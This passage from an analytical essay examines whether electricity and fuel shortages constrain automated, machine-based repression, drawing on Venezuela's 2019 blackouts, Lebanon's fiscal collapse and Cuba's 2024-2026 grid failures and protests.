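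Generating capacity is very unlikely to have been the obstacle for VEN911, because even 7,000 cameras at 16.5 watts each need less than 0.12 MW. Failures were more likely in the local power supply to each camera and its network switch. Any such gap would also have hindered the police later, because officers can search old footage only if the cameras were recording at the time. In July 2025 the interior minister said that cameras had played a "key role in identifying protesters" after the disputed election of 2024, and EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, also cites reports that the police used the system against demonstrators.

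### A model of whom an autocrat protects

On 30 March the government published a schedule of power cuts for April. Morales-Arilla uses the schedule to test a theory about what autocrats do when the economy suddenly worsens.

The three players in his model are the regime, its supporters and its opponents. Everyone suffers the same economic shock, Z, which is the gap between the income people expected and the income they get. Only the opponents also have a political grievance, T. The regime moves first. It can spend on repression, with each extra unit costing more than the last, and it can pay either group to stay at home. Each group then protests if its grievances, less any payment, outweigh the repression it expects. If both groups protest, they share the repression, so each finds protest easier when the other joins in.

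If both supporters and opponents protest, the regime falls. If only one group does, the regime falls with probability p. If neither does, it survives. To avoid certain defeat, the regime can either keep everyone at home, which is safe but takes more resources, or keep one group at home and fight the other. If it fights, it will always fight its opponents, because supporters have no political grievance and take less to satisfy.

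As the shock grows, the country's income falls, and the regime's share of it falls too. Office becomes less valuable while the cost of keeping everyone quiet rises. At some threshold, Z*, the regime stops trying to satisfy its opponents. For middling shocks the threshold is where

p × θ × (Y − Z) = T − 3c/16

Y is the income people expected, θ is the share of income the regime keeps, and c is the regime's capacity for repression. Repression at level κ costs κ²/c. The left side is the income the regime puts at risk by allowing a protest, and the right side is what it saves by no longer satisfying opponents.

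In an invented example, expected income is 100, the regime keeps a fifth of actual income, a protest by opponents has a 25 per cent chance of success, c is 16 and T is 7.7. These values put the threshold at a shock of 6. At a shock of 4, the regime expects to keep 11.5 if it satisfies everyone and 11.4 if it protects only supporters. At a shock of 8, it expects to keep 6.7 if it satisfies everyone and 6.8 if it protects only supporters. Beyond the threshold, every further loss of income leads to larger payments to supporters.

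In the model, a greater capacity for repression raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged. If robots made repression cheaper, a ruler could keep opponents off the streets through deeper crises before having to fight them. But the model includes only the financial cost of repression and doesn't account for machines that stop working when the grid fails.

The model also treats each group as a single person who knows the size of the shock and has no trouble organising, which is an odd assumption for a month in which most of the country was offline. Morales-Arilla describes another weakness. Once the shock is large enough, a regime that has done just enough to keep both groups at home could still face both at once, if each expects the other to march.

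### Night lights and the April rationing schedule

Morales-Arilla measured how badly the first blackout hit each parish by comparing satellite readings of light at night from 7 to 12 March with those from the five days before. Parishes are Venezuela's smallest administrative areas, with about 24,000 people on average. He measured loyalty to the regime by the share of the vote that Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, won in 2012, his last presidential election. Journalists at the Venezuelan outlet Prodavinci had copied the rationing schedule from the web, and he used it to code each parish as either wholly exempt or subject to some cuts. About 48 per cent were exempt.

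The grid limits whom a government can supply, so he compared parishes in similar positions on it, accounting for their nearest substation, their distance from it and their distance from Guri. In this comparison, a parish whose lights had dimmed by one standard deviation more was 5 percentage points less likely to be exempt from rationing. A parish where Chávez's vote share was one standard deviation (about 13 points) higher was 8 percentage points more likely to be exempt.

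The model's main prediction is that loyalty should matter more the worse the blackout is. The third column of the table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure to the blackout in a parish or municipality with average support for Chávez. The last column shows how much that effect changes if support is one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Observations | Effect of exposure | Change with higher support |
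|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exemption from rationing | 1,076 parishes | −4.3 points | +3.4 points |
| Light at night | 25,824 parish-months | −2.0% | +1.5 points |
| Protests per week | 12,144 municipality-weeks | +0.15 | −0.85 |
| Deaths from repression per month | 4,316 municipality-months | +0.02 | −0.19 |

A worse blackout in March raised the chance of power cuts in April by nearly 8 percentage points in opposition parishes, but hardly at all in loyal ones. The data on lights show a similar pattern, and the difference between loyal and opposition areas first becomes statistically clear in April, when rationing began. Protests and deaths in the two groups also diverged in April, about a month after the grid collapsed.

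The estimate for protests is significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest conventional threshold. The estimate for deaths is significant at the 1 per cent level and large relative to the average of 0.15 deaths per municipality per month. About half of it remains when Morales-Arilla excludes deaths at protests. The direct link between loyalty and exemption depends on his controls for the grid. These controls are reasonable, since a government can send power only where lines exist, but without them loyal parishes were no more likely to be exempt.

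He also checked several rival explanations:

- **Swing areas.** Governments sometimes favour places with evenly split votes. He found no such effect, but when he allowed for it the main estimate kept its size and lost its statistical significance.
- **Small local power stations.** Chávez's government had built 117 of them, and they might have let loyal areas manage without the grid. The estimate barely changed, though it became less precise.
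- **Cutting off the internet.** If the aim was to stop opponents from organising online, the pattern should have been strongest where 4G coverage was widest. It wasn't.
- **Oil.** The government might have protected oil-producing areas to keep exports going. The estimate stayed about the same size, but in one version it was no longer significant.
- **Barracks.** The government might have spared garrisons in order to keep soldiers content. In fact, parishes with barracks were less likely than others to be exempt.

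The result on barracks is the most surprising one about priority supply, and it has at least two possible explanations. The government may not have tried to protect its soldiers from power cuts. I would guess it is more likely that barracks had their own generators or lines, so the government did not need to keep a whole parish lit for them. We cannot tell which from the schedule, because it lists parishes.

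The government exempted all of Caracas from rationing, as it had in earlier rounds. Morales-Arilla leaves the capital out of his main calculations so that its special treatment does not produce the result, which reduces the sample from 1,108 parishes to 1,076. The findings hold when he includes it. The exemption is stronger evidence than any of the regressions that a regime can look after itself.

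Morales-Arilla uses two comparisons to link this favouritism to dictatorship. In December 1999, when Chávez had been in office for less than a year and still governed as a democrat, floods killed about 20,000 people in the coastal state of Vargas. Night lights dimmed by about 8 per cent in the areas at risk, and loyal districts fared no better than others. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1992 and 2013, national droughts widened the gap in night lights between leaders' home regions and the rest, but only under dictatorships. The African data can't show whether the gap widened because governments sent help to those regions or because unrest did more harm elsewhere.

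### What rationing meant in Zulia, and who got the power in Accra

People may have received more or less power than the published schedule set out. Alvarenga (2019), writing for Amnesty International, collected accounts from Zulia, at the far end of the grid from Guri. The governor said that the state would have electricity for only four to six hours a day. A resident of Maracaibo, the state capital, described going 120 hours without electricity and two weeks without running water. The mobile signal was weak and disappeared with each power cut.

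Drivers there queued for up to 24 hours for petrol, partly because refineries were producing less and partly because few petrol stations had generators, so the rest could pump only while the mains were on. A grid failure can therefore strand vehicles even when stations have fuel. Police forces may have had their own fuel depots. They had enough transport, or enough officers nearby, to reach some protests. A witness in Maracaibo saw state police and the National Guard fire tear gas straight at a peaceful, mostly elderly crowd.

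Another resident said that there were no police on the streets during the blackouts and that a *colectivo* had threatened to shoot anyone who protested. These few accounts may not hold for the whole state. Still, they describe repression that needs almost no grid power, because an armed neighbour knows who lives in the street and can walk to their doors.

Power rationing in Accra, the capital of Ghana, differed widely from the official schedule and favoured neighbourhoods with better housing, even though Ghana was not a dictatorship. In 2015 the state electricity company promised to rotate cuts evenly among three groups of neighbourhoods, with 12 hours off and then 24 hours on. Volunteers in 32 neighbourhoods texted a civil society project, the Dumsor Report, when their power went off or came back. Over two weeks, on days scheduled to have 12 hours of electricity, the neighbourhoods with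 the poorest housing got about 7.5 hours and those with the best got about 17.5.

Such a gap can arise without anyone ordering it, because a utility short of cash earns more from rich customers, officials live in good districts, and newer equipment fails less often. The Ghanaian figures weaken Morales-Arilla's contrast between democracies and autocracies, because elections evidently did not produce equal cuts. They do not contradict it outright, since he measures favour towards political supporters and the volunteers' reports measure favour towards the well-off. For a ruler with machines to run, steering power towards chosen districts is easy enough to happen with almost no deliberate effort.

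### Power for the capital

Venezuela's experience under rationing is strong evidence against the third premise of the power constraint, that a bankrupt regime cannot reserve enough electricity for itself. The government exempted the capital, which holds the ministries and the headquarters of VEN911, from the rationing schedule. The remaining supply also appears to have been large enough. If the dams were sending out roughly 9,000 to 10,000 MW before the failure, as Molina Guzmán's figures imply, the 400-kilovolt lines alone could have delivered something like 1,300 to 2,000 MW to the centre and west. The imagined machine-based force, with its phone network and data centre, needs 28.4 MW for ten million people, or about 77 MW for Venezuela's population of about 27 million. That would be 4 to 6 per cent of the reduced supply.

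The premise that blackouts limit machine-based repression held up better during the grid collapses. Caracas's exemption from rationing could not help it on 9 March or in the last days of the month, and on 10 April, with rationing already under way, national connectivity again fell to about 10 per cent. The public phone masts did not have enough battery power and diesel to run for a single day. Maduro's government would have needed far more of both, at thousands of sites, to keep its machines running for five days, and there is no sign that it had tried to provide this.

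Maduro's government relied on police, intelligence agents and armed civilians, rather than machines, to stay in power through March. When some officers tried to start a military uprising on 30 April, most of the armed forces did not join. If Maduro had already replaced these men with machines, he would have had to rely on generators during the worst days of the blackout. This is the best support Venezuela gives to the idea that power shortages limit machine-based repression, but it concerns only a few days in a crisis that lasted for months.

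Maduro stayed in office until American forces captured him in January 2026. The operation also damaged a Caracas substation, according to a Venezuelan ministry statement that Airwars recorded. *Blackouts and water shortages grip Venezuela* (Algarra, 2026) reported that outages were still frequent in June, particularly outside the capital, as they had been under Maduro. In February, Azpúrua and Puyosa had described the country's surveillance systems as fully operational.

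## Lebanon since 2019: police and soldiers in a state that could not buy fuel

Lebanon's shortage has lasted more than five years, compared with days for Venezuela's worst blackout. The government ran out of dollars for fuel in 2021, and since then most people have had only a few hours of state electricity a day. Inflation also destroyed the value of the pay of about 130,000 soldiers, police and other security staff. Lebanon therefore allows a rough comparison between underpaid people and machines short of power.

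### How the dollars for fuel ran out

Lebanon's power stations burn imported fuel oil and diesel. The state company, Électricité du Liban (EDL), had not raised its prices since 1994 and lost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cut Off From Life Itself*. The treasury covered the losses, and by 2018 these payments had added more than $40 billion to the public debt. These subsidies helped bankrupt the state, which defaulted in March 2020.

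The worst blackouts came much later. EDL still supplied 12 to 21 hours a day, depending on the region, until 2021, because the central bank kept selling dollars to fuel importers at the old rate of 1,507 lira. By mid-2021 a dollar cost about 20,000 lira on the open market. According to International Crisis Group's *Managing Lebanon’s Compounding Crises* (2021), the bank released dollars later and later from May 2021 as its reserves ran low, and on 11 August its governor announced the end of the fuel subsidy. Importers stopped deliveries because the ministry insisted they sell existing stock at the old price. Drivers queued for kilometres, and many businesses closed when their generators ran dry. On 9 October EDL shut down its last two working power stations, and state electricity fell from at most three hours a day to none.

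About 17 months passed between the default and the end of the subsidy. A ruler who faced an uprising in that period would still have had electricity for much of the day, so power shortages would have limited repression too late to help the protesters.

The grid shut down completely again on 17 August 2024, when the Zahrani power station, the last one running, ran out of fuel. The airport, the port and the prisons lost their state electricity.

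In 2026 the price of fuel rose sharply because of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. EDL had budgeted for diesel at $680 a tonne, but by August the price was near $1,500, according to its statement in MTV Lebanon's *باستثناء المستشفيات... هل تُقطَع الكهرباء عن القطاع العام؟*. Libnanews' *Liban : le courant d’État s’effondre, les générateurs flambent* (2026) reports that the state supplied seven to nine hours of electricity a day in February, about four in July and sometimes two in August.

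According to Bazzi, in *كهرباء «القوات»*, EDL held output to about 500 MW that August to make its fuel last until the next ship. Three more shipments would have raised supply to six or eight hours a day, but EDL did not have the roughly $150 million to buy them. Running so few generators also makes a grid collapse more likely. During each restart, some districts miss their turn and wait up to two days for their next few hours of power.

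### The army's fuel tanks

The shutdown of October 2021 lasted only about a day. International Crisis Group, citing a BBC report, says the army donated fuel from its own storage tanks, which restored the few hours of power people had had before. The central bank then approved $100 million for fuel imports.

The army's gift was 6,000 kilolitres of diesel, or 6 million litres, according to press reports at the time. An efficient power station gets about 4.5 kWh from a litre, so this would have produced 500 MW for a little over two days. The imagined machine-based force from the earlier estimate, scaled down to Lebanon's 6.5 million people, would burn about 208,000 litres a day with the grid completely down, so the same diesel would run it for 29 days. The vehicles of the imagined human force, scaled in the same way, could drive on it for about 100 days.

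If the reported figure is right, the army could spare a month's fuel for such machines when the power stations had none. This is evidence against the third premise of the power constraint, that a bankrupt regime cannot reserve enough for itself. But the army relies almost entirely on foreign donors for fuel, equipment and logistics, according to International Viewpoint's *Lebanon's Sovereignty Battle Isn't Just Over Arms*. Those donors could stop sending fuel if they disliked how the army was using it.

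The army also did well when EDL began to cut off public bodies that had not paid their bills. In August 2026 EDL gave them five working days to pay and exempted only government hospitals, so police stations and barracks were not protected. At the end of 2025 the army command owed $11.8 million, the police $4.6 million and General Security, an intelligence and border agency, about $800,000. Saida Online's *كهرباء لبنان فَعَلَتها... من دَفَع ومن لم يَدفَع؟* (2026) reports that the army paid, but does not name the police among those that did. EDL cut off the public works ministry and the social security fund.

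EDL decided at the same time to give fewer hours of electricity to districts where many people steal it and more to districts where people pay. Venezuela's government had instead favoured its supporters. An army with foreign backers can do well under either system.

### Traffic lights, cameras and telephone exchanges

By 2025 many of the traffic lights and cameras in Greater Beirut no longer worked. Andraos and Keuchkerian (2025) reported for the broadcaster LBCI, in *Roads plagued by chaos, nonfunctioning traffic lights*, that a government committee on traffic safety met that August after years of inactivity and planned to switch the lights and cameras back on. It also planned to put police units and motorbike patrols at the roadside. It is unclear when each device failed, or how many have worked since.

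Power cuts were probably only part of the reason. Traffic lights also need repairs, which Lebanon's local authorities could hardly afford. A town's 300 million lira in fees was worth about $200,000 in 2019 and about $5,000 in 2023, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Empowering Lebanon's Municipalities Amid Crisis*. Towns struggled to fix their streetlights, and many of their workers earned less than $50 a month and left. A camera network can therefore fail for lack of repairs even where there is enough electricity.

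Telephone exchanges depended on regular deliveries of diesel. On 16 January 2022 the exchange in Mazraa, a district of west Beirut, ran out of fuel and went offline. Imad Kreidieh, the head of the state telecoms company Ogero, said about 26,000 subscribers lost their connection, including the command room for internal security. The exchange came back around midday, after a local resident donated diesel. The army had given away millions of litres three months earlier, so Lebanon had enough diesel for one building. Ogero more likely had trouble paying for fuel or getting it to the exchange in time.

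On 2 November 2026 EDL began a wider round of cut-offs, aimed at about 100 public institutions, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Lebanon cuts power to public bodies as electricity crisis deepens* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. The telecoms ministry had owed $8.5 million at the end of 2025, more than any other ministry. MTV Lebanon's *كهرباء لبنان": تحمَّلوا مسؤولياتكم!* found several of the ministry's electricity accounts on the list, in Beirut, Mount Lebanon, the south and the Bekaa Valley. The list does not show whether these accounts supplied exchanges or only offices. Cutting off an exchange would have had a limited effect, because Beirut was getting only two to four hours of state power a day, and any exchange still working already ran on another source for the rest of the day.

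The cut-offs worked as a way to collect debts. EDL announced in MTV Lebanon's *كهرباء لبنان* that by the third day many of the institutions had come forward to settle.

### Fifty dollars a month

In mid-2019 a soldier earned the equivalent of $700 to $1,000 a month. Two years later the same salary in lira was worth less than $50, according to *Lebanon's Security Forces Struggle with Compounding Crises* (Elghossain, 2022). A brigadier-general made a few hundred dollars. In some prisons, inmates shared meals from their families with the guards.

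If the payroll argument is right, a security force should collapse under these conditions. The police did shrink, by around a fifth. They went from 30,000 before the crisis to about 24,500 in 2024, according to EUAA's *Internal Security Forces (ISF)*. Andraos and Keuchkerian give a lower count for the security forces, with a drop of roughly 6,000 from about 28,000.

Most of the 5,500 missing officers do not seem to have deserted. EUAA reports that just over 1,000 police left between October 2019 and May 2024, amid falling pay and contracts that the force renewed against their will. It expected another 500 to retire each year. If retirements had run at that rate since 2019, these departures and retirements together would explain about 3,500 of the missing officers. The government had stopped hiring in 2017, so nobody replaced those who retired.

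The others stayed partly because they could earn money elsewhere. Second jobs were illegal for soldiers, but International Crisis Group found that commanders tolerated them and that some arranged duty rosters around them. The money soldiers earned from taxi passengers and shopkeepers in effect covered part of the army's wages, but a robot could not have made up for missing electricity in this way.

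The forces that remained were less effective. In March 2021 the caretaker interior minister said that they could not carry out 90 per cent of their tasks, though he had reason to exaggerate because the forces needed money. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The State of Lebanon’s Security Sector* (2023) describes depleted vehicle fleets and growing absenteeism, and notes that some crimes, including murder, had risen by almost 90 per cent. It still concludes that the agencies had generally continued to provide effective security. They managed this partly by attempting less. According to a summary of International Crisis Group's *Supporting Effective Policing by Lebanon’s Embattled Security Agencies*, they used makeshift solutions, such as letting communities help to police themselves.

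Foreign governments did much to keep the army together. The United States paid salary supplements directly to soldiers and police, according to The Policy Initiative's *Security Without Legitimacy*. Qatar promised in July 2021 to send the army 70 tonnes of food a month for a year. As late as September 2025, the United Nations force in southern Lebanon handed over 101 vehicles, including cargo trucks, water tankers and ambulances, according to EUAA's *Security institutions*. Without this help many more soldiers might have left, so Lebanon shows that a human force can survive the loss of its pay if someone else feeds it.

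### Wages in lira, diesel in dollars

Inflation changed the relative cost of people and machines. The government paid its soldiers in lira, which the central bank could print, but it had to buy diesel with dollars.

Paying 130,000 security staff $800 a month each would cost about $1.25 billion a year, while paying them $50 a month would cost $78 million. The machine-based force would burn 208,000 litres of diesel a day if it ran on generators around the clock, or about 64,000 tonnes a year. That fuel would cost $43 million at the price in EDL's 2026 budget and $96 million at the August price. The machines' fuel would therefore have cost less than a tenth as much as the payroll before the crisis and about the same as the payroll after it.

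This weakens the payroll argument even apart from blackouts. A bankrupt government with its own currency can let inflation cut its wage bill by more than 90 per cent, and in Lebanon most of the staff stayed. It cannot do the same to the cost of fuel, imported batteries and spare parts, so a ruler who had automated early would lose this way of saving money.

Still, Lebanon could have afforded the fuel. The $96 million it would have cost is 15 per cent of the $635 million that, according to EUAA, the country spent on its military in 2024. A government that put its cameras first could have bought the fuel, though perhaps not in the weeks of August 2021 when importers had stopped delivering.

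### A generator on every street

Lebanese people replaced most of the missing grid power by buying electricity from private operators, who run diesel generators for the surrounding homes and shops. Human Rights Watch, which values this trade at about $3 billion, surveyed 1,209 households between November 2021 and January 2022. The median household got two hours of state electricity a day. Among the poorest fifth, one household in five had no generator supply, compared with one in 50 among the richest fifth. The average household spent 44 per cent of its income on generator bills and still had no electricity for about nine hours a day.

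These generators could have kept street cameras running. A small subscription of 5 amps supplies about 1.1 kW, enough for more than 60 of the AI cameras in the earlier estimate. In October 2021 a basic subscription cost 1 to 1.5 million lira ($50 to $75) a month, about what a junior soldier earned. So for roughly one junior soldier's pay, the state could have powered 60 cameras, with a battery at each for the hours when the generator was off. A lack of affordable electricity was evidently not why Beirut's cameras stayed off.

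Cameras on private generators would also have depended on imported diesel and on the generators' owners. Many generators stopped in August 2021, along with other services. Prices can also jump, and *Liban : l’électricité rallume la colère sociale* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the official generator tariff rose by nearly 60 per cent in 2026. Parties, or people close to those in power, own many of the generators. An owner can switch off a customer, so a ruler who had automated the police to escape disloyal officers would still need the generator owners to be loyal.

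Rooftop solar panels avoid both problems. Solar power supplied less than 1 per cent of Lebanon's electricity in 2019, but by 2023 households and businesses had installed roughly 1,000 MW of panels, along with batteries. The owner of a panel pays for it once and needs no fuel deliveries. If families in a bankrupt country could do this for a refrigerator and some lights, a police force could do it for a camera or a phone mast, which stands in one place and uses a steady amount of power. Robots and data centres need more power, and they need it at less convenient times.

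### A divided state, not a dictatorship

Lebanon's constitution and customs divide power among religious communities, and rival party leaders control parts of the state, so there is no dictator who could have ordered any of this. International Crisis Group explains that the army avoids confronting the parties so as not to test its soldiers' loyalties. The parties could bring armed men onto the street without cameras or a working grid. On 14 October 2021, five days after the grid shut down, a march by supporters of two Shiite parties ended in a gunfight near Beirut's Palace of Justice that killed seven people.

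The neglect of Beirut's cameras is therefore weak evidence of what a dictator would have done. No single leader could count on using them against opponents, and each had other things to spend money on. A ruler who depended on the cameras to stay in power would presumably have given them priority over the traffic lights for diesel.

The soldiers' endurance is also less impressive than it looks, because nobody asked them to save one ruler from a mass uprising while they earned $50 a month. The largest protests began in October 2019, before inflation had destroyed the soldiers' pay. By 2021 their pay had collapsed, but the movement had largely faded, partly because families were busy looking for food, medicine, water and electricity.

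## Cuba, 2024 to 2026: fuel for patrol cars while the phone network fails

Unlike any party in Lebanon, Cuba's Communist Party controls the police, the army, the power company and the only telephone company. It also has good reason to fear a repeat of the protests that broke out across the island on 11 July 2021. Its handling of the 2026 shortage is therefore better evidence of what a threatened ruler protects than the failed cameras in Beirut. Patrol cars kept arriving at protests, while power cuts put about half of the country's phone masts out of service.

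### Thirteen collapses since October 2024

Cuba's power stations are old, and for years the country has struggled to pay for their fuel and repairs. On 18 October 2024 the largest, Antonio Guiteras, failed and the whole grid collapsed. The grid collapsed completely four more times by September 2025, once during a hurricane.

In 2026 the grid collapsed more often, and news organisations counted the collapses differently. ABC News' *Amid dayslong blackouts, life in Cuba revolves around small bursts of electricity* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the one in early August the sixth of the year. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) described the one on 18 September as at least the sixth since January. 14ymedio's *Nuevo apagón total en Cuba por el colapso del sistema eléctrico* (2026) called the September collapse the eighth.

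Eight is the most reliable count of the nationwide blackouts because 14ymedio gives their dates: 16 and 21 March, 6, 10 and 14 July, 2 and 3 August, and 18 September. Earlier counts agree with it. Inayatullah (2026), in *Cuba suffers second nationwide blackout in five days*, counted 10 July as the fourth of the year, and CTV News (2026), carrying an AFP report, counted 14 July as the fifth. The Associated Press probably treated 2 and 3 August as one event, since the grid failed again while engineers were still restarting it.

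Inayatullah also counted the 10 July collapse as the ninth since 2024. On that count, there were five collapses before 2026 and thirteen by 18 September. Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) counted eleven by 14 July, one more than Inayatullah's count, because it started from 2022. These totals exclude partial failures, such as the one that cut off two eastern provinces on 25 October, which The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026) traced to a tripped line.

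The collapse of 18 September also began with transmission lines. One line out of Matanzas, east of Havana, tripped in unstable weather, and then a second tripped. The grid split into eastern and western halves, and both failed within minutes.

Between grid collapses, the power shortage has eased a little since the summer. The largest shortfall on record, 2,341 MW, came on 8 July. For the evening peak on 4 December, the state utility expected to have 1,255 MW against demand of 2,850 MW, according to *La UNE pronostica una afectación de 1625 MW en horario pico* (2026), on the state news site Cubadebate. That would meet 44 per cent of demand, compared with 31 per cent on 5 July. Seven thermal units were out of service, three because of breakdowns and four for maintenance.

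Solar power has become an important exception to the shortage. On 3 December the country's solar parks produced 4,418 megawatt-hours, more than six times what the imagined machine-based force would use in a day. A blockade of tankers cannot stop solar generation, but without batteries the power is unavailable after dark, and the deepest cuts that day came at 7.40 p.m.

### A blockade on top of decay

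President Trump cut off Cuba's oil in January 2026, shortly after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, which had been a major supplier. He threatened tariffs on goods from any country that sold or gave oil to the island. By mid-July the United States had allowed in only one Russian tanker, which brought 100,000 tonnes of crude in March. Inayatullah reports that this covered about two weeks of energy needs, and that Cuba needs more than 100,000 barrels of oil a day.

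The United States tightened the blockade in the autumn. In October, CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* (2026) reported that the United States had stopped 90 shipments of biodiesel. On 5 November the Treasury imposed sanctions on two Cubans, six companies and two ships, according to The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026).

The Cuban government blames the long American embargo for the state of the grid, and the US government blames mismanagement. The dates suggest that the grid was already failing and that the blockade made it fail more often. It collapsed five times in the fifteen months before 2026, and then eight times in the six months from mid-March. Lack of fuel also slows each restart. After each of the first two collapses in July, engineers needed more than 24 hours to restore power across the island, and some outlying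 provinces waited several days.

Cuba is poor evidence for the first premise of the power constraint, that fiscal crises cut a country's electricity and fuel, because a foreign power stopped its oil. It is a severe test of the third premise, that a regime cannot reserve enough of both for itself. A bankrupt government with open ports can usually find the dollars for one small cargo of fuel, but Cuba's government could not be sure that any cargo would arrive.

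### Phone masts without batteries or diesel

Etecsa, the state telephone monopoly, ran short of backup power early in 2026. On 2 March the generator at the telephone exchange in Cárdenas, a town in Matanzas province, broke down. The batteries soon ran flat, and the company tried to borrow a generator from another institution, with the provincial government's permission. Four days later a state newspaper reported that service had partly returned.

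El Toque's *This Is How Internet Is Being Rationed in Cuba* (2026) reports that Etecsa's provincial director then announced a timetable for generators in the municipalities. If there was fuel, they would run for six hours a day, from 8 to 10 in the morning, 1 to 3 in the afternoon and 7 to 9 at night.

Good batteries could have extended those six hours. But the company's director in Villa Clara, another central province, had said in February that most of its backup batteries had failed and that the rest could not last through such long cuts. An Etecsa official in Sancti Spíritus explained in CiberCuba's *ETECSA acknowledges that power outages are leaving areas of Sancti Spíritus without...* that frequent blackouts ruin batteries because the batteries seldom get a full charge. Only 21 of that province's 70 exchanges had a generator.

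Etecsa said in June that power cuts put about 47.5 per cent of mobile base stations nationwide out of service, along with 56.5 per cent of street cabinets, the roadside boxes that connect homes to the telephone and internet network. It is unclear whether all these sites were ever down at once. The base station figure is close to the earlier estimate of about half for the imagined country.

During a grid collapse in March, national internet traffic fell by 65 per cent and took nearly 29 hours to recover fully. The loss was less severe than in Venezuela in 2019, when the network almost disappeared. Police tracking phones in Cuba would have lost many of their targets, but not all.

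### Which sites got solar panels

China donated 5,000 solar systems worth more than $114 million. The government assigned 2,671 of them to sites it ranked as strategically important, across 168 municipalities. Of those, 240 went to Etecsa.

Etecsa's plan for Matanzas gives priority to the seats of municipal government, which get systems of 16 to 24 kW. Ordinary masts get 5 to 7 kW, and small equipment sites get 2 kW. The telephone centre in Limonar has 24 kW of panels and 80 kWh of batteries, and works when the national grid is down, according to CiberCuba's *We must take care of the golden goose that brings the dollars*. If the centre used 5 kW, the batteries alone would run it for 16 hours.

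The solar kits are less adequate for the phone masts. With the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, a 5 to 7 kW kit yields 25 to 35 kWh, which would run a small 2 kW mast for 12 to 18 hours, or a 5 kW mast for less than a third of the day. In Sancti Spíritus, the company focused on keeping the larger towns connected, while many villages lost service during the longer power cuts.

A regulation forbids Etecsa to charge the solar kits' batteries from the grid, so several cloudy days can leave a site without power even when the grid is working. In Santiago de Cuba, thieves stole panels from at least three sites in May and June, cutting off more than 560 users.

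CiberCuba attributes the priority to money, because Etecsa earns foreign currency for GAESA, the armed forces' business group. Nothing in the plan suggests that surveillance was the motive, though officials in each municipal seat presumably benefit from a working line. Even with a monopoly, dollar income and a claim on donated panels, Etecsa could not keep half of its masts running through the cuts. This supports the claim that power shortages limit a force that depends on thousands of scattered sites.

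### Patrols and arrests from May to September

In mid-May the energy minister, Vicente de la O Levy, said the Russian fuel had run out and Cuba had "absolutely no fuel oil or diesel". That same week, Havana residents reported large numbers of police vehicles on the streets, according to El Toque's *Blackouts, Police and the Streets Heating Up in Cuba* (2026). People protested for at least five days in a row. El Toque verified images of one person's arrest in the Ayestarán and Tulipán area. Local sources said the arrest followed a street blockade on the night of 13 May.

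A larger deployment followed on 10 June in Santiago de Cuba, the country's second city. *Una manifestación popular en Santiago de Cuba vigilada por 20 patrulleros* (Sarmiento Pérez, 2026) relies on neighbours, one of whom asked not to be named. At about nine in the evening, in the dark, people began banging pots and shouting for food and electricity. One neighbour counted 20 patrol cars, a special brigade vehicle and about 20 motorbikes with plainclothes agents. The police surrounded the area and the protest gradually broke up. Before dawn they returned with a van and, according to the same neighbour, took away 18 people for allegedly throwing stones at a clinic and a bakery.

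In Regla, across the harbour from old Havana, about thirty residents protested outside the Communist Party's office on 18 June. The next day people overturned rubbish containers and set them on fire. By the weekend soldiers and police were patrolling the busiest streets, and 14ymedio photographed them. Its reporter could not send the pictures until the following day because the power cuts had left so little phone service (Hernández, 2026, *Militarizan las calles de Regla después de varios días de protesta*).

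In early July residents of Luyanó, a district of Havana, blocked a street for hours after more than 45 hours without electricity and three days without water. Police cleared the road and detained at least 24 people after the protest, according to Diario de Cuba's *Nuevas protestas por los apagones tensan al régimen cubano* (2026). Activists' pictures from a later protest in La Lisa, in the west of the city, showed a truckload of soldiers, agents in civilian clothes and police filming the crowd.

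There is less evidence for September, and it concerns known critics more than crowds. Around the time of the eighth collapse, 14ymedio reported that State Security, the political police, had kept journalists and activists from attending a cultural event at the American embassy. The father of a man imprisoned over the 2021 protests posted a photograph of a patrol car outside his home.

### How little petrol the patrols need

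Residents and opposition outlets concluded from these scenes that the police have a guaranteed supply of fuel. Sarmiento Pérez treats the quick response in Santiago as proof, and quotes the mother of a former conscript who says the army's supply is even more secure. The reporting shows vehicles turning up for months while most of Havana's petrol stations were closed or empty, so the police must have had some protected source. But none of it describes a depot, a delivery or an official allocation, and we can only guess how much fuel the police had in store.

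The minister's remark is consistent with the patrols, because he was explaining why power stations could not run. Power stations burn fuel oil and diesel, while most patrol cars burn petrol. Troop trucks need diesel, but far less than a power station does.

The human force in the earlier estimate would burn 90,000 litres of fuel a day, or about 570 barrels, which is around half of one per cent of Cuba's normal oil needs. From May through September it would burn about 87,000 barrels, less than the country normally uses in a day. Cuba's real force may be several times larger, but it would still need only a small share of the country's normal oil supply.

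One social media user whom Hernández quotes argued that the electricity problem would shrink if the police stopped wasting fuel on deployments. But parking every patrol car would have powered very few homes. Burned in generators, 90,000 litres a day would produce a steady 14 MW, and the shortfall was about a hundred times larger even in December.

Responding to protests takes even less fuel. The Cuban Observatory of Conflicts counted more than 1,300 protests in May, or about 42 a day. If 20 patrol cars had gone to every protest and each car had burned 18 litres, they would have used roughly 15,000 litres, or 95 barrels, a day. A government can reserve that little fuel even under blockade, which counts heavily against the premise that it cannot keep enough for its own forces.

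Keeping the phone masts running would have taken about two and a half times as much fuel as the vehicles, by the earlier estimate, but still less than 1.5 per cent of Cuba's normal oil needs. The government had less reason to look for that fuel because it had human police on the street. If its survival had depended on the masts, it could probably have found much of the fuel, though it would also have needed generators and drivers to deliver the diesel.

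### Does protest bring the lights back?

A government short of electricity can still use it as a reward, by reconnecting a district where residents are protesting to get them to go home. This would favour opponents, whereas Venezuela's government had favoured loyal areas.

Cuba's government made one concession of this kind to Havana as a whole. After an outburst of anger over the cuts, the energy minister promised on television to share the blackout hours more evenly and to review the protected circuits, which never lose power. The rotation changed for about a week, according to Freire Santana (2026) in the opinion piece *La falsa rotación de los apagones en Cuba* ("The false rotation of blackouts in Cuba"). In July, President Miguel Díaz-Canel was still asking officials to review which circuits had priority.

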